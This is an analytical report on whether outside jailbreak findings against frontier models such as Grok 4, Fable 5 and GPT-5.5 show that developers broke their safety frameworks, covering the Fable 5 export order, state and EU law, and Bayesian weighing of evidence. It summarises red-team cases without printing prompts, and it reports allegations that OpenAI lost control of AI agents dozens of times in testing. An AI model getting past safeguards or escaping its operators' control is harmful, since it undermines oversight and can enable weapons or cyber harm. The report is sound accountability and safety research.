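The new filters appeared six days after the release. According to the tester, they blocked some questions about chemical weapons, biological weapons and self-harm, but none of the methods in the post. The tester saw no further changes after the conversation with xAI. The timing suggests that public criticism made xAI act sooner, but the company may have been planning the filters anyway.

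These tests couldn't contradict a published determination, because xAI hadn't published one. Nolan (2025) pointed this out on 17 July in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Futurism reported that Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, told critics it was "false" that the company hadn't tested for dangerous capabilities. xAI may therefore have reached a conclusion before the release, but outsiders couldn't compare it with their own results.

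xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gave the company's public conclusion six weeks after launch, that Grok 4 presented a "low risk" of malicious use and loss of control. xAI had sent the model thousands of harmful requests in several languages. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, it answered 0% of them when asked directly and no more than 1% when xAI added jailbreaks.

Both xAI's results and the July results could be accurate, even though they appear to contradict each other. xAI was describing the product available in August, which had filters and a system prompt containing its refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. The requests also differed. xAI's showed a clear intention to commit a crime, which its policy required Grok to refuse, while the anonymous tester had claimed an educational purpose. A model could refuse nearly all of xAI's requests and still answer many of the tester's,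 unless a filter caught them.

The card doesn't mention the July tests or explain what xAI had changed since launch. It describes "previous generations of Grok" as willing to help with serious crimes. It calls the filters model-based, but the tester had thought they searched for keywords. Either xAI had replaced them or the tester had guessed wrong. xAI gave no separate results for the filters. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticizes the same omission and adds that nobody had published an outside assessment of xAI's safeguards.

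A good outside assessment would have been valuable, because xAI's own tests showed that Grok 4 knew a great deal about biology. The model scored 60% through the API and 71% in the app on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. xAI compared these scores with 22.1% for human experts, who took the full test, which includes images. xAI added filters for biological weapons because of the model's abilities, so its claim of low risk depended heavily on these filters, which it barely described.

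xAI kept working on them. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) announced a "new and more robust input filter model" that November. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) again reported almost no harmful answers in ordinary chat, with or without jailbreaks. A month later, Grok 4.20 answered about a fifth of the biology questions that SecureBio wanted it to refuse.

xAI's published results also got worse on AgentHarm, which measures whether a model will carry out harmful tasks that take several actions. The rate was 14% for Grok 4 and 30% for Grok 4.20. Anyone who looked only at the chat results would have missed this.

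### What do frameworks require after new evidence?

Under OpenAI's commitments, an outside result can start a review of its safeguards or capability tests, but OpenAI decides whether the evidence is good enough and whether to change its conclusion. A stricter framework could require a developer to repeat its determination whenever an outside test passed a set score.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy dealt with jailbreaks more directly. For models under its ASL-3 standard, the company had to show that it could find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to keep them from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. This is a sensible test, because a jailbreak that works for a day is less useful to an attacker than one that works for two months, but the policy set no deadline that an outsider could check.

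Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they reviewed described major actions, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". It was also unclear who had the final say. A tester who sends a company strong evidence can't predict from such wording whether the company will run new tests, change a filter or do nothing.

Bug bounties give testers somewhere to send a finding and a reason to send it, but the public doesn't normally learn what the company concluded. A company could pay a researcher for a jailbreak, patch it and leave its published safety claims unchanged.

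### What the law adds

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Developers can't be fined for a mistaken statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

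An outside test could still matter a great deal under this rule. Suppose a company says in January that its filters stop nearly all requests about biological weapons. In March, a university team sends the company a jailbreak that gets 90% of those requests past the filters. If the company repeats its claim in April without fixing anything, it will have a much harder time arguing that the April statement was reasonable. A dated private report might therefore be useful evidence later, even if the tester never publishes it.

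SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The incidents it lists include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and deaths or injuries after someone steals a model. The list doesn't include jailbreaks that researchers find and report without anyone getting hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and lets the state seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones if developers make false statements. An Illinois law will go further on outside checks by requiring developers to have third parties audit their safety practices, though how much the auditors find will depend on the access they get.

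The European Union's code of practice comes closest to a trigger for re-evaluation. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that their case for calling the risk acceptable has been seriously undermined, for example by a better elicitation method or a serious incident. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions, and for companies not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test or publish in line with its conditions. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the Act, including for giving misleading information in response to a request.

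The company still makes the first judgement about whether a test has undermined its case, but the EU code, unlike a voluntary framework, requires it to explain that judgement to a regulator.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government used export law to act on an outside finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time Washington had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

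Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it. Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

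Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

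### Did the jailbreak cause the order?

The government gave more than one explanation. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the letter's formal grounds included the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, which the company understood to be a jailbreak.

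Officials who spoke anonymously described the jailbreak as central to the decision to impose export controls on Anthropic. One said the government had consulted the National Security Agency on Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Officials had first urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Another official called the controls "a last resort" in a Politico report cited by IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

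Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave Congress a different account in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he wouldn't confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. It also reports that other departments hadn't reviewed the order. Kessler's answer doesn't rule out that Amazon's finding was part of the evaluation.

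The administration also had older complaints. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable was released. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos than the government had approved, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China. Anthropic and the government were also in a long dispute over military use of its models.

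The jailbreak almost certainly explains the timing of the order, which came a day after Jassy's call. It explains the scope less well, because a weakness in Fable's safeguards is an odd reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and went only to trusted users. Concern about who could get access to the underlying model would better explain that restriction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted at the time that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders had to rely on leaks and Anthropic's account.

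### Was the finding serious enough?

Anthropic had said at Fable 5's launch that narrow jailbreaks were likely and that no tester had yet found a universal one, so Amazon's result didn't contradict its claims. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the exploit demonstration that Fable had written. If those results hold, withdrawing Fable did very little to keep that code from attackers.

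Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, didn't mention the exploit code. It described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and said Fable had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code in its second statement, on 30 June. The omission made the result sound less dangerous than it did in Amazon's report, though it probably didn't change the actual danger.

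One official told Axios that other models were less capable than Mythos, so the government didn't regard them as national security threats. Officials' worry about Mythos was reasonable, because a method that got Fable to find simple bugs might have got it to find much worse ones in harder code, where weaker models would fail. Anthropic's comparison can't rule this out, because it tested other models on the same flaws. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. The best check of that claim would have been to try the technique on a wide range of difficult targets and publish the results.

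### The fix and the retest

With the government's help, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier works more than 99% of the time, and that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop variations of it.

The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Fable passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code. Opus 4.8 might refuse some requests, but otherwise the user can still get similar help from this older model. This makes sense if the aim is to protect Fable's more advanced abilities, but the new filter did little about the specific output that had alarmed the government.

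Researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong", but gives no numbers from their tests. FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 that summer, which gives this view some independent support, though FAR.AI wasn't retesting Amazon's method.

The Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

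Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, to help companies and governments agree on when to act. Its criteria resemble those in the Frontier Model Forum's later proposal. Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the capability it unlocks. Another criterion, how easily others could find the jailbreak, depends partly on whether the tester publishes a working prompt. That is a good argument for reporting privately first, but it also gives developers a reason to ask testers to stay quiet for longer than a fix requires.

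The company opened a HackerOne programme for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 and promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It says it will start adding preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It will also share significant findings and new safeguards with the government, which can then test the fixes itself. This should make retests more common, but the company's promise doesn't include publishing what officials find.

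## Does a contradicting result show that a framework was broken?

A contradicting result usually doesn't show that a developer broke its own framework. A jailbreak or a high test score can cast doubt on what the developer said about a model, but several other things must also be true for it to show a breach, and outsiders can check only some of them. It helps to ask how surprising the result would be if the developer had done everything it promised.

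### From a dangerous answer to a broken framework

Suppose a university team gets a chatbot to explain how to produce a pathogen and concludes that the company broke its framework. That conclusion depends on five steps, any of which can fail.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The answer is hazardous | It is wrong, incomplete or easy to find elsewhere |
| The team tested the system the developer assessed | The developer has since changed the model or its filters |
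| The harm is within the developer's claim | The claim covers a different weapon, a different kind of user or a larger number of deaths |
| The determination was therefore wrong | Other safeguards would have stopped a real attacker |
| A developer following its framework would have known | The framework didn't require a test that would have found the problem |

A model can give a hazardous answer even if its developer's determination was right. OpenAI says of its GPT-5.6 models that severe harm requires "a chain of successful steps", and that it designed its safeguards to stop an attacker who has completed one of them. If so, the team's answer may be one completed step, and OpenAI's determination could still be right. This argument is convenient for OpenAI, since outsiders can hardly carry out a whole attack to disprove it, but it has some merit because real attacks do take many steps.

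The last step fails if the developer's tests were poor but met the framework's requirements. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi called OpenAI's tests of that model "pretty thin" and doubted that they would pick up new dangerous capabilities. If the tests were that weak, OpenAI could have run them all correctly and still missed a danger. thezvi was nonetheless reassured about GPT-5.5 itself, mostly by people's reactions to it.

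A developer that knew about a problem may still have been free to release the model under its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". To prove a breach, an outsider would have to show that the leaders accepted more risk than the framework allows, and the framework doesn't give a figure for that limit.

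Small doubts about each of the five steps add up. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is only about 33%. At 90% each, it is 59%. Even if the argument fails, the developer may still have broken its framework. For example, it may have skipped half its tests and been lucky that the model was harmless.

### How much should a finding change the estimate?

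A contradicting result is evidence that a developer broke its framework only to the extent that the result is more likely if the developer broke it than if it didn't. Two examples with invented numbers show how much this matters.

Suppose a reader who hasn't yet seen any outside tests thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer broke its framework when it released a model. Out of 100 such releases, the reader would expect 20 breaches and 80 releases without one.

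In one example, specialists attack the model for two weeks and find a universal jailbreak. They would succeed on 90% of the 20 releases with a breach, but also on 60% of the 80 without one, because even careful developers can't stop everyone. So 18 of the 66 releases they jailbreak involve a breach, and the reader's estimate should rise from 20% to about 27%.

In the other example, an amateur finds a jailbreak in ten minutes, reports it, and finds that it still works two months later. This would happen in 50% of the releases with a breach (10 releases) and 5% of the others (4 releases). The estimated chance of a breach should therefore rise to 10 out of 14, or about 71%.

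The specialists' jailbreak is only 1.5 times as likely after a breach as without one, while the amateur's is ten times as likely. The amateur's jailbreak is therefore much better evidence of a breach, even though it would follow only half of all breaches.

Nobody knows how often developers really break their frameworks, and the answer depends heavily on the starting estimate.

| Estimate before the finding | After the specialists' jailbreak | After the amateur's jailbreak |
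|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 34% |
| 20% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 91% |

Two reasonable people can therefore read the same report and disagree about whether a breach is likely, only because one already trusted the company more.

The best testers may succeed whether or not a developer followed its framework, in which case their success is not evidence that the developer broke it. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. The time its experts need is more informative, because it varies so much between models.

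A failed attack is also evidence. If the specialists in the example found nothing after two weeks, the estimate should fall from 20% to about 6%, because only 2 of the 34 releases on which they would have failed have a breach.

Several jailbreaks of one model are probably not independent evidence of a breach. If skilled people can jailbreak the model at all, ten groups of them will probably manage it, so the tenth success adds almost nothing to the first. If each finding is 1.5 times as likely after a breach as without one, like the specialists', treating ten of them as independent would raise the estimate from 20% to about 94%, which is probably too high.

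### What makes a finding telling?

A contradicting result is stronger evidence that a developer broke its framework if following the framework would probably have prevented the result. This is why it matters if a safeguard was easy to break. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If a stranger then broke the model with a prompt copied from social media, either the search or OpenAI's response to its results would have gone badly wrong. OpenAI might have done everything it promised, though, if breaking the model took a team of experts a month.

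Any estimate of the effort needed to find a jailbreak has to account for the tester's special access. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal policy guidance, let the institute read the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections. Testers without that help might need far longer to find the same jailbreak. OpenAI's invitation to the institute is also some evidence that the company was following its framework, which calls for outside stress tests of safeguards.

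The finding also has to fall clearly within the developer's claim. If a company promises only to block help with biological weapons, its model is equally likely to answer questions about explosives whether or not the company keeps that promise, so those answers wouldn't be evidence of a breach.

Tests of the current flagship with its ordinary settings are better evidence of whether a developer broke its framework than tests of older or smaller models, which developers may deliberately protect less. When The New York Times asked Claude about a microbe that attacks crops, Claude refused and suggested continuing with an earlier version, which described in detail the conditions in which the microbe would do the most damage. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford said the company offered the switch intentionally, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. The earlier version's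 answer suggests that this policy has a weakness, but not that Anthropic's staff were ignoring it.

Blind grading by experts and replication by another team make a false alarm less likely. Suppose the amateur in the earlier example wrongly reports a lasting jailbreak in 20% of cases where there isn't one. That adds 2 false reports among the releases with a breach and about 15 among the others. A report would then raise the estimate to 38% instead of 71%.

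*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore asks researchers to disclose whether reviewers knew which attack or model they were judging, and how they settled disagreements. FAR.AI met part of this standard. When its staff disagreed with the automated grader, they rechecked the answer without knowing the earlier verdicts. But the staff were experts on jailbreaks, not weapons, so they could judge whether an answer was specific and relevant but not whether it was correct.

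The strongest sign that a developer broke its framework is probably a jailbreak that keeps working after the developer has heard about it, because an outsider no longer has to argue that the developer should have known. OpenAI's framework commits it to reviewing its safeguards when it gets good evidence that they aren't working. OpenAI could still have done the review and judged the jailbreak harmless, but that would be a poor excuse if experts grading blind had found the answers dangerous and another team had confirmed that the jailbreak still worked.

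The Times also found a possible sign that a weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards had persisted. In 2023, Kevin Esvelt used ChatGPT's instructions to gather the unassembled parts of a pathogen, which a colleague took to a White House meeting as a warning. Nearly three years later, Times reporters used a standard jailbreak to get ChatGPT to discuss details of the same virus. OpenAI had plenty of time to strengthen its safeguards on that subject. But the article doesn't describe how useful the details were or show that the same weakness had lasted since 2023.

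### Failed attempts that nobody hears about

Testers are more likely to publish a jailbreak that works than a week of failed attempts. With enough testers and models, someone will find a working jailbreak whether or not any developer has broken its framework.

Suppose 50 teams each spend ten minutes attacking the same model. Each has a 50% chance of success if the developer broke its framework and a 5% chance if it didn't, independently of the others. At least one team is virtually certain to succeed if the developer broke its framework, but the chance is still 92% if it didn't. A reader who put the chance of a breach at 20%, and then hears only that somebody jailbroke the model in ten minutes, should raise that estimate to about 21%.

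The same result would be very informative if the reader knew how the other 49 teams did. Under these assumptions, a breach would be almost certain if 25 of the 50 teams had succeeded, and very unlikely if only 3 had.

Selection can also happen within a single study, such as when a researcher tries hundreds of prompts, stops as soon as one works, and reports only that one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends reporting the number of separate searches, the rule for stopping, and any failed calls and retries. It also recommends repeating complete runs to see how much the result depends on chance.

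A further recommendation is to ask the original question, without a jailbreak, as many times as the attack was allowed to try. Suppose a jailbreak gets five attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and obtains answers to 40. The model answers 12 of the same requests when asked plainly once, and 30 when asked plainly five times. The jailbreak therefore adds 10 answers, but comparing it with a single plain attempt would suggest that it adds 28.

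FAR.AI's leaderboard avoids much of this problem because the team ran the same attacks on every model and reported the failures too. Timm and colleagues also say the expert who chose 500 of the attacks didn't tailor them to any one model. So Grok and Gemini didn't do badly just because somebody had spent longer attacking them.

Many other comparisons are less fair. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that differences in attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer, because the tests measured different things or measured them badly. If one model fails 40% of the time and a competitor's fails 10%, the gap may come from the choice of requests or grader. Even a fair comparison shows only that one company did worse than another, not that it did less than its own framework requires.

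The selection of which results become public sometimes favours developers. David Relman, who couldn't name the chatbot that gave him an attack plan, said its developer had added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient. That might be a more serious problem than most published jailbreaks, and nobody outside the company can check it against the company's framework. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies zero on committing to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

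### Six cases

None of the six best-known results is nearly as strong evidence of a breach as the amateur's jailbreak in the invented example. The last column is a judgment about the evidence that a framework was breached, which is often much weaker than the evidence that a safeguard failed.

| Case | What suggests a breach | Main weakness in the argument | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
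| o3 and virology | o3 outscored specialists on a hard test | OpenAI had run the questions and published its own result | Almost none |
| Claude Opus 4 | FAR.AI got past the safeguards in about six hours | It obtained chemical weapons content, but Anthropic had aimed the safeguards at biology | Weak |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours | OpenAI changed the safeguards before release | Almost none |
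| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nearly half of an expert's attacks were universal | Google DeepMind had placed the model below its weapons threshold | Weak |
| Grok 4.5 | More than three-quarters of the same attacks were universal | xAI promised only that the risk would be "acceptable" | Modest |
| New York Times transcripts | Experts found some answers alarming | Scientists chose which conversations to share, and nobody graded them blind | Almost none |

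The virology score for o3 may be a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion, but not to think that the company skipped its tests. Stronger evidence against the conclusion wouldn't change this much. The AI Security Institute found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they used a leading model rather than the internet alone. That task is closer to OpenAI's threshold than a quiz for experts is, although writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out. Even if o3 was among the models they used, the result would show that OpenAI made a mistake in judgment, not that it failed to follow its procedure.

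FAR.AI later also got past Claude's biology filters, which would have fallen within the scope of Anthropic's claim. But that took around 40 hours of work, and the weakness was patched after FAR.AI reported it. A careful developer could easily have missed this jailbreak, and Anthropic's policy called for patching it quickly.

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak came from a test that OpenAI had arranged, but OpenAI released the model before UK AISI could confirm the fixes. That might be a breach of its framework if the company's safety panel didn't know that the check had failed, or had no other good evidence that the fixes worked. Only the panel's records, and not further attacks on the model, could settle this.

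Gemini and Grok had similar weaknesses, but Google DeepMind had a better defense than xAI. If Google DeepMind was right to place Gemini below its framework's threshold, the jailbreaks don't show that it broke the framework, no matter how many there were.

Of the six results, the one for Grok 4.5 is the strongest evidence of a breach. FAR.AI tested xAI's current flagship through the company's own API, and the attacks were cheap and covered subjects within xAI's framework. A company that had carefully judged the risk acceptable would probably have tried attacks of this kind first. However, xAI might have tried them and decided that the answers weren't dangerous enough to matter, and FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate. The result should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a breach, but to well below 71%.

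The Times transcripts have several of these weaknesses, so they are better evidence that chatbots sometimes give worrying answers than that any particular company ignored its rules.

### Can only internal records show a breach?

Some critics think easy jailbreaks show that developers don't take their frameworks seriously. FAR.AI's results support this view, since the models that failed lacked defences that other companies already use. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the Times that models' safeguards are "like a flimsy wooden fence". A company that doesn't block an easy, well-known attack on its flagship model has probably chosen to prioritise other work.

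But a company can put little effort into safety and still follow its framework, if the framework requires little. The critics might answer that this makes things worse, because a promise means little if no jailbreak can contradict it. That is a fair criticism of the framework, whether or not anyone broke it.

Others argue that an outside test can't show a breach, because the evidence is inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an "information asymmetry" between the people who carry out a framework and almost everyone else, including senior managers and the board. It distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company followed its framework, from an adequacy review. A jailbreak is mostly evidence about adequacy, meaning whether the framework and the way the company applies it are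 good enough.

A compliance reviewer could read governance documents and internal reports, interview staff, and inspect the monitoring systems and code. If the framework requires a safety panel to see all test results before a release, an email sending the panel three missing results the day after the release would be better evidence of a breach than even a large number of jailbreaks.

Internal reviews can fail too. Homewood and colleagues warn that an inaccurate review could create a false sense of security, and that employees may withhold information. Anthropic's May 2025 policy committed it to outside compliance reviews roughly once a year. A company could pass such a review while selling a dangerous model, because Stelling and colleagues note that these reviews covered procedure and "not substantive outcomes".

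Outsiders can show some breaches without internal records, because some promises are about what a company will publish. For example, xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card.

OpenAI faces a similar accusation. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 at least three times that year. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it will assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra didn't mention these tiers and instead used the older *Preparedness Framework*, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control.

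OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them. Still, this argument for a breach is stronger than one based on any of the six test results, because anyone can compare the specific promise with public documents.

Documents don't show whether a developer broke its framework when the framework's wording is unclear. In February, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misbehaviour by the model that its framework requires at High cybersecurity capability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a misreading but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Even full access to OpenAI's records might not have resolved the dispute, since both sides seemed to agree on much of what the company had done and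 disagreed about what it had promised.

Real incidents can also be evidence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company failed to comply with its own internal policies. It relies largely on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days and which OpenAI says it learned of from Hugging Face. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. These are allegations, and they concern experimental internal models, not released ones. But if OpenAI had promised constant oversight of these tests, as the complaint says, learning about an attack from the victim is hard to reconcile with that promise.

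The state also wants the internal records. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If an attorney general has this much trouble getting the records, a university team has little chance.

A reviewer can still use an outside test to decide what to look for. After FAR.AI's results, a reviewer at xAI could ask whether staff had tried similar attacks on Grok 4.5 before release, how many had worked, and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. These are factual questions that the reviewer could answer if the company kept records and shared them. Many companies haven't promised to do that. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI, for example, commits in its framework to outside checks of its security and safeguards but not to an audit of whether it follows the framework.
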